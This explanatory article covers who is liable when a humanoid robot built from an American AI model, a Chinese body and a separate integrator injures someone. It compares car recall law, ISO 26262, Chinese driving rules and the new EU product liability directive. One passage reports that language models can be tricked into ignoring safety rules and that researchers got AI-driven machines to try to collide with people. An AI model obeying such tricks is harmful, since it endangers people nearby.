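# Who answers for an unsafe robot when its AI model, its body and its integrator come from rival countries

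## How a robot's AI model, body and assembly came to be split between countries

A humanoid robot is a machine of roughly human shape that can walk, see and handle objects. Several companies usually help make one. A model maker trains the AI model that interprets the scene and chooses the robot's actions. A body maker builds the frame, motors, joints, sensors and low-level controller. An integrator joins the model and body, adapts them to a task and supplies the working robot to a deployer, such as a warehouse operator. These companies are often in different countries, sometimes rival ones. If the robot breaks someone's wrist, the injured person has to work out which company is responsible, and each company has a reason to blame another.

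The NVIDIA Isaac GR00T Reference Humanoid Robot is a clear example of this split between countries. The American chip company NVIDIA announced it in Taipei on 1 June as a standard machine for academic laboratories (NVIDIA, 2026). NVIDIA provides the AI model, GR00T, and the onboard computer, Jetson Thor. The body is an H2 Plus from Unitree, a Chinese company, and the five-fingered hands come from Sharpa, which is based in Singapore (Jungco, 2026, *Nvidia, Unitree, and Sharpa Launch New Humanoid Robot for Physical AI Research*). The first named users were Ai2, Stanford and UC San Diego in the United States and ETH Zurich in Switzerland. Unitree says the robot is 1.82 metres tall, weighs about 70 kilograms and can lift 15 kilograms at peak, and asks users to keep "a sufficient safe distance" from it.

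It is unclear whether any laboratory has received an H2 Plus. No delivery seems to have made the news by early December, though deliveries to universities rarely do. NVIDIA said that Unitree would sell the robot from late 2026. Rev Lebaredian, an NVIDIA vice president, named October and said that anyone could buy it, according to NDTV's *Nvidia moves beyond AI chips, strikes major deal with Unitree*. In June, the American distributor's product page, RoboStore's *Unitree H2 PLUS Humanoid Robot*, listed a price of $150,000 and showed none in stock. American buyers have faced another obstacle since late July, when the US Federal Communications Commission said it would ban new imports of foreign-made humanoids, according to ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026).

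### From an instruction to a moving arm

Suppose a researcher tells the robot to put a jar on a shelf. Cameras in its head and wrists send images to the Jetson computer, which runs GR00T. GR00T is a vision-language-action model, which means it turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. The first version, which NVIDIA released in 2025 for other developers to customize, had a slower part that interpreted the scene and the instruction and made a plan, and a faster part that turned the plan into continuous motion.

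That output does not drive the motors directly. If the arm shot forward with a heavy jar, the robot might topple, so another program has to work out how the legs, waist and arms should move together. Engineers call this whole-body control. In the reference robot it comes from Unitree, while the GR00T 1.7 software comes from NVIDIA, according to Fierce Sensors' *Humanoids are insanely hard to build, but Nvidia has a plan* (2026). Whole-body control directs the actuators, which each combine a motor, gearing and control to move a joint. The H2 Plus has 31 powered joints in its body, and each Sharpa hand adds 22. A humanoid's controller often has to update its commands about a thousand times a second, according to *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, a study of the parts market by the consultancy McKinsey.

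The hardware is divided in the same way. Unitree lists one Intel computer for "Platform Functions", a second for "User Development", and the Jetson module as a separate accessory. The labels suggest that Unitree keeps the first for its own software and leaves the second to the customer. Each company therefore knows its own layer well but knows little about its neighbour's. The table shows the rough pattern for this robot, though contracts and software licences could change any row.

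| Layer | Who controls it | What that party can see | What that party can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | NVIDIA, then any laboratory that retrains it | Training data and test results | The model, through a new release or further training |
| Onboard computer | NVIDIA | The computer's design and known faults | Hardware design and system software |
| Low-level controller | Unitree | Balance, joint positions and motor effort | Control software, through updates |
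| Actuators | Unitree for the body, Sharpa for the hands | Factory tests and returned parts | Later production batches |
| Integration | NVIDIA, Unitree and the laboratory between them | How the parts behave together | The combination, its settings and its limits |
| Deployment | The laboratory | The room, the people in it and the robot's records | Where, when and near whom the robot works |

Two of these rows matter a good deal after an accident. NVIDIA says that researchers keep control of their robot data, telemetry (the readings a robot sends out as it runs) and logs. This is good for privacy, but the model maker may never learn of a dangerous movement unless the laboratory sends it the records. Unitree advertises over-the-air upgrades, which let the body maker alter a robot after the sale, so a robot that injured someone may be running different software by the time an expert examines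 it.

The division of work between the model, body and assembly also varies from one project to the next. According to NVIDIA, Agile Robots, a robot maker in Munich, changes the GR00T N1 model it receives by training it further to run Agile's own two-armed machines. Another body maker, Booster Robotics, gives developers both high-level and low-level access to its T2 humanoid, Chen writes in *Meet Booster T2*. With high-level access, a customer's program typically commands a walk or a turn, and the body maker's software handles the balancing. Low-level access usually lets the program command the joints directly, so the customer takes over part of the body maker's job.

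None of the parties involved in the reference robot quite fits the word "integrator". NVIDIA chose the combination and put its name on it, Unitree sells it, and the laboratory teaches it tasks. The integrator tends to be easier to identify in commercial robots. Sereact, a German company, is plainly the integrator of the robots it runs. Rojas (2026) reported in *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design* that Sereact uses GR00T in training its own software for handling goods and runs that software on arms from Universal Robots, a Danish maker.

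Joining the parts of a humanoid robot is hard, and no standard component does it. A car has an engine control unit that a supplier can certify for safety, but McKinsey points out that humanoids have no equivalent. Most makers connect a graphics-chip board for perception, separate controllers for the joints, and custom software that passes messages and handles faults. According to McKinsey, these parts are capable but were not designed for the coordination and safety integration that a humanoid needs. The robot's safety therefore depends heavily on the custom software, which no outside supplier has tested.

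### Why the bodies are mostly Chinese

The split makes commercial sense. Laboratories used to spend much of their time getting a robot to work at all, and Lebaredian told reporters that the results were "franken-robots", according to Fierce Sensors. A reference design saves them that work. It also suits NVIDIA, which supplies computing and software for other firms to build on and does not sell finished robots, as Rojas notes. The model also goes out of date sooner than the steel and aluminium body. NVIDIA introduced GR00T 2 on 9 November 2026, according to Docca (2026) in *Practice Makes Precise*, which made the GR00T 1.7 software announced in June out of date within half a year.

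China leads by a wide margin in building robot bodies. The research firm Omdia counted about 15,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, ABC News reported. The Chinese makers Unitree and AGIBOT each shipped more than 5,000, together at least two thirds of the total. The American companies Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer. The bank Barclays put China's share of deployments at around 85%. A Chinese business column, DoNews' *宇树科技补短板* (2026), credits Unitree with more than 5,500 robots and 37% of the market, which fits Omdia's total. These figures are a fair guide to who builds bodies, but a poor guide to where people are at risk, because a robot in a university basement counts the same as one that lifts crates all day.

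The brand on a humanoid robot also doesn't show where its parts come from. McKinsey estimates that the parts cost $30,000 to $150,000 in total. Actuators, which move the joints, make up 40 to 60% of that, and computing and control another 10 to 15%. Many of the moving parts, including motors, power electronics, magnets and bearings, resemble electric car parts that China already makes in volume.

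Magnets are the biggest bottleneck in the supply of robot parts. Strong, compact motors need magnets made with rare-earth metals, and according to McKinsey, China does about 69% of the world's rare-earth mining and 90% of magnet processing and refining. Tesla designs its own actuators but still depends on that supply, and Elon Musk has said that magnet shortages affected production of Optimus, the company's humanoid. Other parts come from a wider range of makers, and a single leg may have suppliers in four countries. Japan's Harmonic Drive and Nabtesco make precision gearboxes for the joints, as do Chinese firms such as Leaderdrive. Sweden's SKF makes the roller screws that some designs use to push a limb in a straight line.

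For computing, the dependence is reversed. According to McKinsey, most humanoid makers buy ready-made computers, most prominently NVIDIA's Jetson series. NVIDIA says Boston Dynamics and the British firm Humanoid are among the companies that have put Jetson Thor into their robots. The Chinese columnist 付 (2026), in *理性看待宇树与英伟达合作，在开放中炼就更强大的自主*, described NVIDIA's deal with Unitree as a trade in which NVIDIA needed a body and Unitree needed a brain. He added that Unitree could switch to a Chinese brain if necessary, and that it planned to spend nearly half of the 4.2 billion yuan from its share offering on its own models. DoNews was more worried, warning that a body maker without a strong model could become an appendage of its chip and software suppliers.

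TechNews' *與輝達合造人型機器人，宇樹科技在中國陷入質疑* (2026) reports that critics in China called Unitree's partnership with Nvidia a security risk that could leak Chinese technology and data. The Pentagon, meanwhile, has put Unitree on its list of firms that it says have ties to the Chinese military or aid it. Yet more than 40% of Unitree's revenue comes from outside China, according to NDTV.

### Companies that make both model and body

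Some companies develop the whole robot in-house. Tesla adapted the computer from its self-driving cars for its Optimus robot, linking the AI model, motion control and safety logic in a single system. McKinsey calls this approach uncommon because few other companies have the scale or chip expertise. Figure AI has its own robot software, Helix, which competes with NVIDIA's. Agility Robotics trains a whole-body control model for its own humanoid, Digit, and has placed robots with the logistics company GXO and the parts maker Schaeffler, according to NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (2026).

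If an Optimus injures a worker, Tesla holds the records from both the model and the joints, and cannot blame a separate model maker. This helps the injured person, but making robots in-house reduces the number of companies that might be responsible without leaving only one. Tesla still buys magnets, and Agility trained its control model with NVIDIA's simulation tools. NVIDIA also lists Figure and Boston Dynamics among the companies that develop humanoids with its models and simulators.

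In November 2025 the Munich company Agile Robots launched Agile ONE, an industrial humanoid with the company's own AI model, and said it would build the robot in-house in Germany (Agile Robots, 2025). In October 2026 it announced a smaller research humanoid, Agile ONE SN, which uses NVIDIA's GR00T AI model and Jetson Thor computer and has hands from a supplier called WUJI. It is due in early 2027. Its safety functions are to be connected to NVIDIA's Halos safety system, but that work was unfinished when the robot was announced, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达扩展机器人平台，人形机器人参考平台计划明年初推出* (2026). Someone injured by Agile ONE SN would therefore have a quite different set of companies to pursue than someone injured by Agile ONE.

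A robot can also be split between countries that are not rivals. NVIDIA planned research robots with makers in the United States, Europe and South Korea, according to EHangzhou (2026). *LG Teams With NVIDIA For AI Factory Transformation And GR00T Humanoid* (Lilly, 2026) reports that LG of South Korea is developing a two-legged humanoid that will run on GR00T. Those robots will also have several makers, and an injured person may still have to sue abroad. Rivalry adds the chance that one government blocks a repair or a payment, or that courts on one side ignore judgments from the other.

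### The law in outline

A company that sells a robot has regulatory duties and can also be liable for harm the robot causes. Before the sale, it must assess the risks, meet safety requirements and keep technical records. Afterwards, it may have to report serious accidents. A public authority enforces these duties and can impose fines or order a recall. Fines go to the state, so an injured person has to seek compensation through liability, by making a claim against a company and, if necessary, suing it. A company can break a safety rule without hurting anybody, or owe damages despite following every rule.

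In a product liability claim, the injured person normally has to show that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the injury. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the design in one unit, such as a gearbox that leaves the factory with a cracked tooth. A design defect is present in every unit, such as a controller that lets the arm swing at full force when a person is in reach. A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or to tell users about a danger they could not be expected to notice. Lawyers argue over wording such as Unitree's advice to keep a "sufficient" distance, which gives no figure in metres.

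AI models fit this scheme awkwardly. Every copy of a given release of GR00T is identical, so a dangerous behavior in the model looks like a design defect, but the behavior came from training and no engineer designed it. If a laboratory then trained the model further, the laboratory and the original developer can argue about whose design it was. European law avoids some of this difficulty by using a single test of whether the product is as safe as people are entitled to expect. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly counts software as a product.

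Under ordinary negligence law, the victim must also prove that the company was careless, which is difficult when the company holds the evidence. Under strict liability, a company can be liable for harm from a defective product even if it took every reasonable care, but the victim must still prove the defect. Many US courts judge a design by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm, which brings back much of the argument about carelessness.

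When several companies are liable for the same injury, the law needs a rule for dividing the loss. Suppose the loss is €500,000, and a court would assign 50% of the responsibility to the model maker, 30% to the body maker and 20% to the integrator. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can collect the full €500,000 from any one of them. If the integrator pays, it can claim €250,000 from the model maker and €150,000 from the body maker, a right called recourse. If it cannot collect from a body maker in a rival country, it loses that €150,000 in addition to its own €100,000 share. Where each company owes only its own share, the injured person bears the €150,000 loss instead. Many American states limit joint and several liability in some way, and a supply contract can cap or waive recourse.

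The missing €150,000 matters for safety as well as for fairness. A supplier has less financial reason to run another test if it expects somebody else to pay for the harm, although it may still fear for its reputation or lose customers. The victim and the public need safety accountability, which means duties to prevent harm, to explain a failure and to repair or pay for it, each enforceable against a named party. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) lists unclear accountability and liability among the risks of AI in physical machines. Its example is a highly autonomous robot surgeon that removes a healthy organ by mistake, leaving people unsure whom to blame and how to collect damages.

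There are four main views on what to do. The first is that the company selling the finished robot should answer for all of it, because it chose the parts and is the easiest to find. The second is that model makers and parts suppliers should also be liable to the victim, because they are the ones who can correct their own products. Third, some governments and security officials want to keep robots from rival countries out of the market, so that nobody depends on a supplier their courts and inspectors cannot reach. The fourth view is that countries should rely mainly on shared standards, certification and insurance. Perlo and colleagues support part of this approach, calling for mandatory testing, certification and industry-led standards.

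## The view that the company selling the finished robot should answer for it

If the seller answers for the whole robot, the injured person has a single company to pursue, and that company is left to recover what it can from its suppliers. American courts adopted much the same rule for cars. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a wheel with defective wooden spokes collapsed and threw the driver out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, but Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that Buick was "responsible for the finished product" and should have inspected it. California's Supreme Court went further in *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964), making the maker of the finished car strictly liable even when the defect began in a supplier's part.

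The argument rests mostly on what the seller knows and can do. As the integrator, it decides which model goes on which body. It knows, for example, that the robot will lift crates beside people, while the model maker may not know what the model will be used for. It is often the first company able to test the whole robot, so it can catch faults that neither supplier would find alone, such as a model that commands a quick turn while the body is carrying a heavy load. It can also write safety terms into its purchase contracts. In *Humanoid robots and the law* (2026), the law firm Hill Dickinson expects contracts that divide responsibility between developers, integrators and users to become more important.

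The injured person benefits from not having to work out whose part failed. Ian Stewart, a product liability lawyer in California, writes in CLM, an insurance-claims publication, that finding the defective component in a humanoid may take forensic engineering that did not exist five years ago. Stewart does not conclude that the seller alone should answer, but his point supports those who do, because under their rule a worker with a broken wrist would have to prove only that the robot was defective. After the seller had paid, the companies could argue over whether the gearbox or the AI model was at fault.

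Some carmakers have accepted the idea, at least in public. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said that Volvo would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. Volvo sold no such car at the time, so the promise carried little risk. In *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任*, the Chinese legal scholar Pi Yong reaches a similar position through criminal law. Pi argues that when a self-driving car kills someone, China's existing offences fit poorly, whether applied to the producer, the user or anyone else, and that the person in the driving seat should not have too heavy a duty to step in. Pi would therefore make the producer responsible for safety for as long as the car is in use, with criminal penalties for a producer that refuses this duty in serious cases.

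### Recalls when the defect is in a supplier's part

US recall law applies this view to vehicles. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and noncompliance responsibility*, a vehicle maker is responsible for any safety defect in the vehicle "or in any item of original equipment", which broadly means the parts that come with a new vehicle. If the cooling fan in a new truck's engine tends to break apart, the truck maker has to recall the truck and fix the fan, even if it made neither the fan nor the engine.

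Reporting the defect to the government is a separate duty, which the part maker may share. If only one vehicle maker uses the part, a report from either company counts for both. If several use it, the part maker must report the part and each vehicle maker must report its own vehicles, according to the rule's text on FindLaw. Requiring separate reports makes sense because no single carmaker can know how many other vehicles contain the part.

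The engine maker Cummins asked what would happen if a fan maker refused to report. The US road safety agency's chief counsel, Frank Berndt (1983), replied in *FMVSR INTERPRETATION* that, assuming the fan was a component of Cummins's engine and several truck makers used it, the fan maker and every truck maker would have to report. If the fan maker refused, the duty would pass up the supply chain to Cummins, and if neither reported, both could face penalties.

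These rules cover only road vehicles, but they would transfer fairly well to robots. If NVIDIA's Jetson Thor computer had a dangerous fault, NVIDIA would report the computer, and each company that sold robots containing it would recall and repair its own. Responsibility for software installed after delivery is harder to assign. The regulation makes the manufacturer of a replacement part responsible for that part. A new AI model that a laboratory installs a year after delivery looks more like a replacement part than original equipment, so the duty might shift to the model maker, or to the laboratory if it has retrained the model. A recall duty also settles only who must fix the defect, not who finally pays for it, as the long recall of Takata's airbags showed.

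### How carmakers and suppliers divide the safety work

Besides recalls, which come after the sale, the car industry has a method for dividing up safety work while engineers are still designing the car. It comes from ISO 26262, a voluntary international standard for the safety of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Under ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the carmaker and its suppliers "jointly comply" with the requirements. They agree who is responsible at each stage, from the first concept to scrapping, and record their roles in a development interface agreement. The same requirements apply between a supplier and its own suppliers.

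According to slides from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, the interface agreement names a safety manager on each side, lists each company's tasks, and sets out the documents they will exchange and the safety targets they must meet. The standard lets the companies decide how to divide the work. Automotive SPIN (2021) points out that a carmaker could even assign the hazard analysis, the study of what might go wrong and how badly, to a supplier. The carmaker would still have its recall duties in the United States, because the law decides who answers to the public, whatever the companies agree.

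An integrator could borrow the form. Part of an agreement for a robot that moves crates near people might look like this, with illustrative entries.

| Task | Integrator | Model maker | Body maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Lists the dangers at the site and ranks them | Discloses known failures, such as missing a hand in dim light | Discloses top speed, greatest force and the ways the robot can fall |
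| Speed near people | Sets a limit, say 0.25 metres a second for the hands | Trains and tests the model to stay below it | Enforces it in the low-level controller, whatever the model's output |
| Lost or impossible commands | Defines a safe response, such as lowering the load and crouching | Provides a warning signal when the output is unreliable | Makes the robot reach that position within an agreed time |
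| Testing | Tests the complete robot at its task | Supplies results for the exact model release | Supplies results for the exact controller version |
| Updates | Retests the robot before approving any change | Gives notice of each new release | Sends no over-the-air update without approval |
| Accidents | Preserves the robot's records | Explains the model's output | Explains the joint and force readings |

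Under such an agreement, the body's controller could enforce the speed limit, so the integrator would no longer have to trust the AI model to keep the arm slow. But something still has to detect when a person is nearby. If the same model does that job and misses a worker, the limit won't switch on. A careful integrator would ask for a separate sensor, and the agreement would have to say who supplies and tests it.

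Suppliers may not want to hand over their designs, particularly to a customer in a rival country. The car industry has faced this problem too. Its German association, VDA, has drawn up a table of this kind for the industry's cybersecurity standard. For several sensitive documents the entry is "short as deliverable and full at location", meaning the customer receives a summary and can read the complete version at the supplier's premises. Unitree could offer the same for its controller software, but this would work only if the integrator's engineers could travel to China and knew what to look for.

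ISO 26262 covers dangers from malfunctions and expressly leaves out "nominal performance", or how well a system does its job when nothing has broken. This gap matters more for robots than for brakes. Suppose a robot grabs a worker's sleeve because its AI model mistakes it for packing material. The computer is sound and the software has run as its developers built it, so on a narrow reading nothing has malfunctioned.

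### What Chinese rules require of carmakers

China has been writing the carmaker's responsibility into its rules. These rules are also a guide to what Chinese regulators might one day require of robot makers. They distinguish between driver assistance, where a person is still driving, and automated driving, where the car does all the driving under set conditions.

Drivers bear most of the responsibility when they use driver assistance. In February the Supreme People's Court published guiding criminal cases under which drivers remain fully responsible for safe driving after switching the system on, according to Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026). Makers still have duties, and a national standard that takes effect on 1 January 2027 covers data recording, user training and safety guarantees by the manufacturer, according to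 Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026).

If a defect in the car and a mistake by the driver together cause an injury, the victim can claim compensation from both the driver and the car's producer or seller. The court confirmed this in a September opinion on AI disputes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide that its author compiled with the help of language models and describes as non-authoritative.

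A draft revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law would move responsibility towards the maker when a car is driving itself. The revision, which had its first reading on 25 August, would be China's first national law to address the technology, according to Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law*. If a car breaks a traffic rule in automated mode, its manufacturer or importer would have to deal with the violation, as reported in Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026). A company that thinks the automated system had nothing to do with the violation would have to prove that. The provision covers traffic violations, but for injuries the draft relies on compulsory insurance and the usual rules on fault and defective products. The revision was still a draft in late November.

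Makers will also have to show their safety work before they sell. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) described a draft standard that would require a safety management system and let inspectors examine the maker's safety case, its documented argument that the car is safe enough. China issued the final standard in July, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It requires automated driving to be at least as safe as a qualified, attentive driver, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

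The most useful Chinese document for robots is an older guide, *智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点实施指南*, which four ministries issued in 2023 for companies that want to test automated cars on public roads. It requires carmakers to sign development interface agreements with the suppliers of safety-related parts. It also requires agreements on the safety of the intended function, which covers cases where a system works as designed but misreads the scene, a risk that ISO 26262 doesn't address. The carmaker must also understand the driving system's control strategy, hardware and software, and the interfaces between perception, decision and control.

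Under the guide, though, insurance, not the carmaker, pays first after a crash in automated mode. If the automated car's side owes more, the business operating the car pays and can then recover the money from a carmaker or system developer that was at fault. The operator must carry at least five million yuan of accident cover for each car, on top of the compulsory policy. For robots, the equivalent would be for the injured worker to claim from the warehouse operator.

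The pilot guide also requires the carmaker and operator to upload video of an accident within two hours and submit a report within three working days. A company that withholds the required information without good reason bears responsibility for the accident. A similar rule for robots would give a body maker or model maker a strong reason to release its records, if the authorities could enforce the rule against it.

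### Where a robot integrator is weaker than a carmaker

A carmaker that needs a brake specifies the stopping distance, the pedal force and the temperatures the brake must survive, and the supplier builds and tests the brake to match. A robot integrator often takes a general model and a general body as they are, then looks for a job they can do together. It is also likely to be smaller than its suppliers. Sereact, the German integrator, can hardly dictate terms to NVIDIA, and an integrator that orders 20 bodies from a company shipping thousands a year won't get its own version of the controller.

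The contrast is real, but not all car parts are like brakes. Semiconductor Engineering's *Distributed Development Of IP And SoC In Compliance With Automotive ISO 26262* explains that car chips contain blocks of circuitry whose designers do not fully know the final use when they deliver them. The industry calls such a part a "safety element out of context". Its maker writes down assumptions about how customers will use it, and the customer has to check that they hold in the actual car. ISO exempts these parts from the interface-agreement rules, along with other off-the-shelf hardware and software that has passed a separate qualification.

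A model maker could likewise list its assumptions, such as good lighting, objects under five kilograms and no children in the room, and the integrator would then check the warehouse against the list. Lighting and weight are easy to check. Assumptions about how the model will handle instructions or scenes that its training never covered are harder, and nobody can list them all.

American work trucks are probably a closer parallel than ordinary cars. Specialist firms buy an unfinished truck from a large manufacturer and add a crane, a tank or a delivery body. *Manufacturer defect reporting requirements in the work truck industry* (Raybuck, 2017) explains that these firms count as manufacturers and must certify that the completed truck meets federal safety standards. So a small company can answer for a finished product built on a much bigger company's machine. US rules help it by requiring the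 maker of the unfinished truck to supply a document explaining how to complete the vehicle so that it still complies. A robot integrator needs the same kind of information from its suppliers, and it can't count on market power to get it.

Supporters of seller responsibility can reasonably reply that nobody forces an integrator to use a part it cannot verify. If NVIDIA won't disclose how often its model fails to detect a hand, the integrator can choose another model, restrict the robot to a fenced area or decline to sell it. ISO 26262 already requires carmakers to evaluate a supplier's capability before choosing it. If enough integrators refused unverifiable parts, suppliers would have to disclose more or lose sales, even if no victim ever sued them. An integrator can also verify the limits around a model, such as the speed limit in the controller, without understanding the model itself, though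 the robot will then work more slowly.

Refusal works less well when the seller has few assets. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of causing €10 million of harm, and a €50,000 test would remove the danger. The expected harm is €100,000, so the test is worth doing. But an integrator with assets of €2 million can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only €20,000. Unless it has insurance or worries about its reputation, it saves money by skipping the test. A rival that pays for the test will have a more expensive robot. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and holding the seller responsible for everything does not solve it.

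The seller may also be the hardest company to reach. Unitree sells the NVIDIA reference robot, so under this view the only company an injured person could claim against could be in China. Car law deals with this problem by holding importers responsible. American vehicle law counts a company that imports cars for resale as a manufacturer, and China's draft law would make the importer answer for an automated car's traffic violations. A similar rule for robots would give an American victim a claim against the distributor, which may be much smaller than Unitree and know far less about how the robot works.

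## The view that model makers and parts suppliers should be liable too

If a robot's seller is small or in a distant country, an injured person may have a good claim but collect very little. Supporters of wider liability would let the victim claim against the model maker and the parts suppliers as well. They also argue that this would make robots safer. If GR00T tends to miss a hand in dim light, NVIDIA has the training data and earlier test results, and can issue a corrected release. An integrator with a copy of the model can train it further on dim scenes, but it can't easily check whether the extra training has made the model worse at something else, and its fix doesn't help other companies' robots.

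One model may drive many brands of robot, so a single fault can turn up in all of them. Perlo and colleagues point out that people can trick language models into ignoring safety rules, and that robots running on these models inherit the weakness. Researchers have used such tricks to get AI-controlled machines to try to collide with people. The weakness is in the model, though an integrator can add a filter.

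Suppose 20 integrators each run 100 robots on the same model, and the model makes a certain dangerous movement once in every 10,000 robot-months. Each integrator would see it about once in eight years and might put it down to bad luck. If all 20 reported to the model maker, the model maker would hear of it about every five months. If a proper test for the fault costs €50,000, the integrators would spend €1 million in total if each ran it. The model maker could run it once, though it would still have to try the correction on several bodies.

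A company of NVIDIA's size can also pay for a serious accident, so it lacks the small integrator's reason to skip the test.

### What changes in Europe on 9 December

Much of this view is about to become law in the European Union. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a product liability directive from 1985 and covers products first supplied in the EU after 8 December 2026. A robot first supplied there in November 2026 stays under the old rules even if it hurts someone in 2028.

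Liability under the new directive is strict. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data files. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for property they use exclusively for work. If a humanoid breaks a warehouse worker's wrist and wrecks a pallet of televisions, the worker can claim for the injury under the directive, but the warehouse company can't claim for the televisions. An insurer that has paid the worker may be able to bring the claim in the worker's place.

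The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) now treats software as a product in its own right, whether it is stored on the robot or runs in the cloud. Its recitals, the explanatory notes at the front, include AI systems as software and treat their developers as manufacturers.

A victim can therefore claim against a model maker in two ways. If the integrator built the model into the robot, or agreed to someone else doing so, the model is a component. Its maker is liable when a defect in the model makes the robot defective, and the integrator is liable for the same harm. If someone added the model without the robot maker's agreement, the victim can still claim against the model maker, because the model is a product in its own right. The same rules apply to actuators, hands and controllers.

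When courts judge whether a product is as safe as people are entitled to expect, or as the law requires, they must consider its foreseeable uses, the other products people are likely to use with it, and any ability it has to keep learning after the sale. Under the European Union's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes, so NVIDIA could not defend GR00T simply by arguing that no engineer wrote the movement that broke the wrist.

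NVIDIA would have two better defences, because a component maker escapes liability if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from instructions that the product's manufacturer gave it. If an integrator took a model trained on tabletop tasks, put it on a 70-kilogram humanoid and fitted no separate sensor to detect people, NVIDIA would blame the integrator's design.

A manufacturer also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This is called the development risk defence, and it could help makers of AI models, since the models' failures often surprise the people who trained them. EU countries may drop the defence. Finland will continue to do without it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey of all 27 member states, *EU Product Liability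 Directive* (2026).

### Updates and retraining

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. The European Union's new directive removes that defence for faulty software, faulty updates and missing safety updates, as long as the product remains within the manufacturer's control. A company keeps control if it can supply updates, itself or through somebody else. Unitree would therefore be liable for an over-the-air update that made the arms dangerously fast, or for failing to send an update that safety required.

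NVIDIA's position is less clear. It can offer a new version of GR00T, but a laboratory that has downloaded and retrained the old one chooses whether to install it. A court would have to decide whether NVIDIA still had control. The rule might also lead a supplier to give up the ability to repair its product remotely in order to limit its liability.

Retraining can also turn the laboratory into a manufacturer. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into commercial use, takes on a manufacturer's liability. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment, and increases the danger or changes its nature. NVIDIA releases GR00T for others to retrain, so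 it would have trouble arguing that it did not foresee retraining. It might have a better argument that it did not foresee a particular use, such as lifting hospital patients. The company that made the change is not liable for defects in parts that the change did not affect.

### How a victim can prove a defect

The burden of proof stays with the worker. But once the worker has shown enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the robot obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. According to the European Union's recitals, a robot that lacks legally required logging equipment can be presumed defective on this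 last ground.

If the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the worker needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. Under the recitals, which give machine learning as an example, the worker does not have to explain how an AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive's duty to disclose evidence applies to the parties in the lawsuit and leaves evidence held by third parties to national law. This is a strong practical reason for making suppliers liable. If the worker could sue only the integrator, the directive would not require NVIDIA to disclose its test results or Unitree its controller records. As defendants, both would have to produce their evidence or face a presumption that their own products were defective.

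### Who pays, and who can be sued inside the EU

Liability under the directive is joint and several, and no contract between the companies can reduce what the worker receives. National law governs recourse between the companies, with one exception. If a robot maker has agreed by contract not to pursue a small software firm for a defective component, the directive requires it to keep that promise. For a supplier as large as NVIDIA, national law decides whether such a promise is valid.

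If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the European Union's directive also makes the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative liable. If neither exists in the EU, the fulfilment service provider, a company that stores, packs or dispatches the product for somebody else, is liable instead. If the victim can't identify any liable company in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month. The same rule can apply to an online marketplace if buyers would reasonably take it for the seller.

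This should work fairly well for a Chinese body, since someone has to import the 70-kilogram machine into the EU. But if an integrator in Munich downloads an AI model such as GR00T directly from an American website, there may be no separate importer, and the victim may have only the integrator to pursue locally.

Under the directive, a company can also be liable as the manufacturer if it presents itself as one by putting its name or trademark on the product. The 1985 directive had a similar rule, which the EU's Court of Justice applied in *Ford Italia* (2024) after a car's airbag failed to inflate in a crash. A German Ford company had built the car and an Italian one had distributed it. The court held that the distributor could count as the producer because it shared the Ford name. NVIDIA has put its name on the reference humanoid, so a European court might hold it responsible for the whole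 robot, including the body that Unitree built.

### Free and open models

The directive excludes free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. If a university publishes an open-source AI model for robots and a company builds it into a product, the company is liable for defects in the model and the university isn't.

Giving a model away does not by itself qualify it for the exclusion, because the directive also covers free commercial supply. NVIDIA lets developers download GR00T and sells the Jetson computers that run it. A court could well call that a commercial activity, but the point is untested. Nicolas (2026) points out in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that courts will have to decide even the basic question of when a software fault entitles someone to compensation.

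### Which countries have passed the law

Each member state has to write the directive into national law by 9 December, and several will be late. Germany scheduled its parliamentary vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that month. In late November, the law firm Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), which covers central and south-eastern Europe, listed three countries as ready and six as still working on drafts. For most other countries, the latest overview is Reed Smith's from late summer, so some may have made progress since.

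| Progress | Member states | Latest information |
|---|---|---|
| Law passed | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania, Slovakia | Late summer for Lithuania, late November or December for the others |
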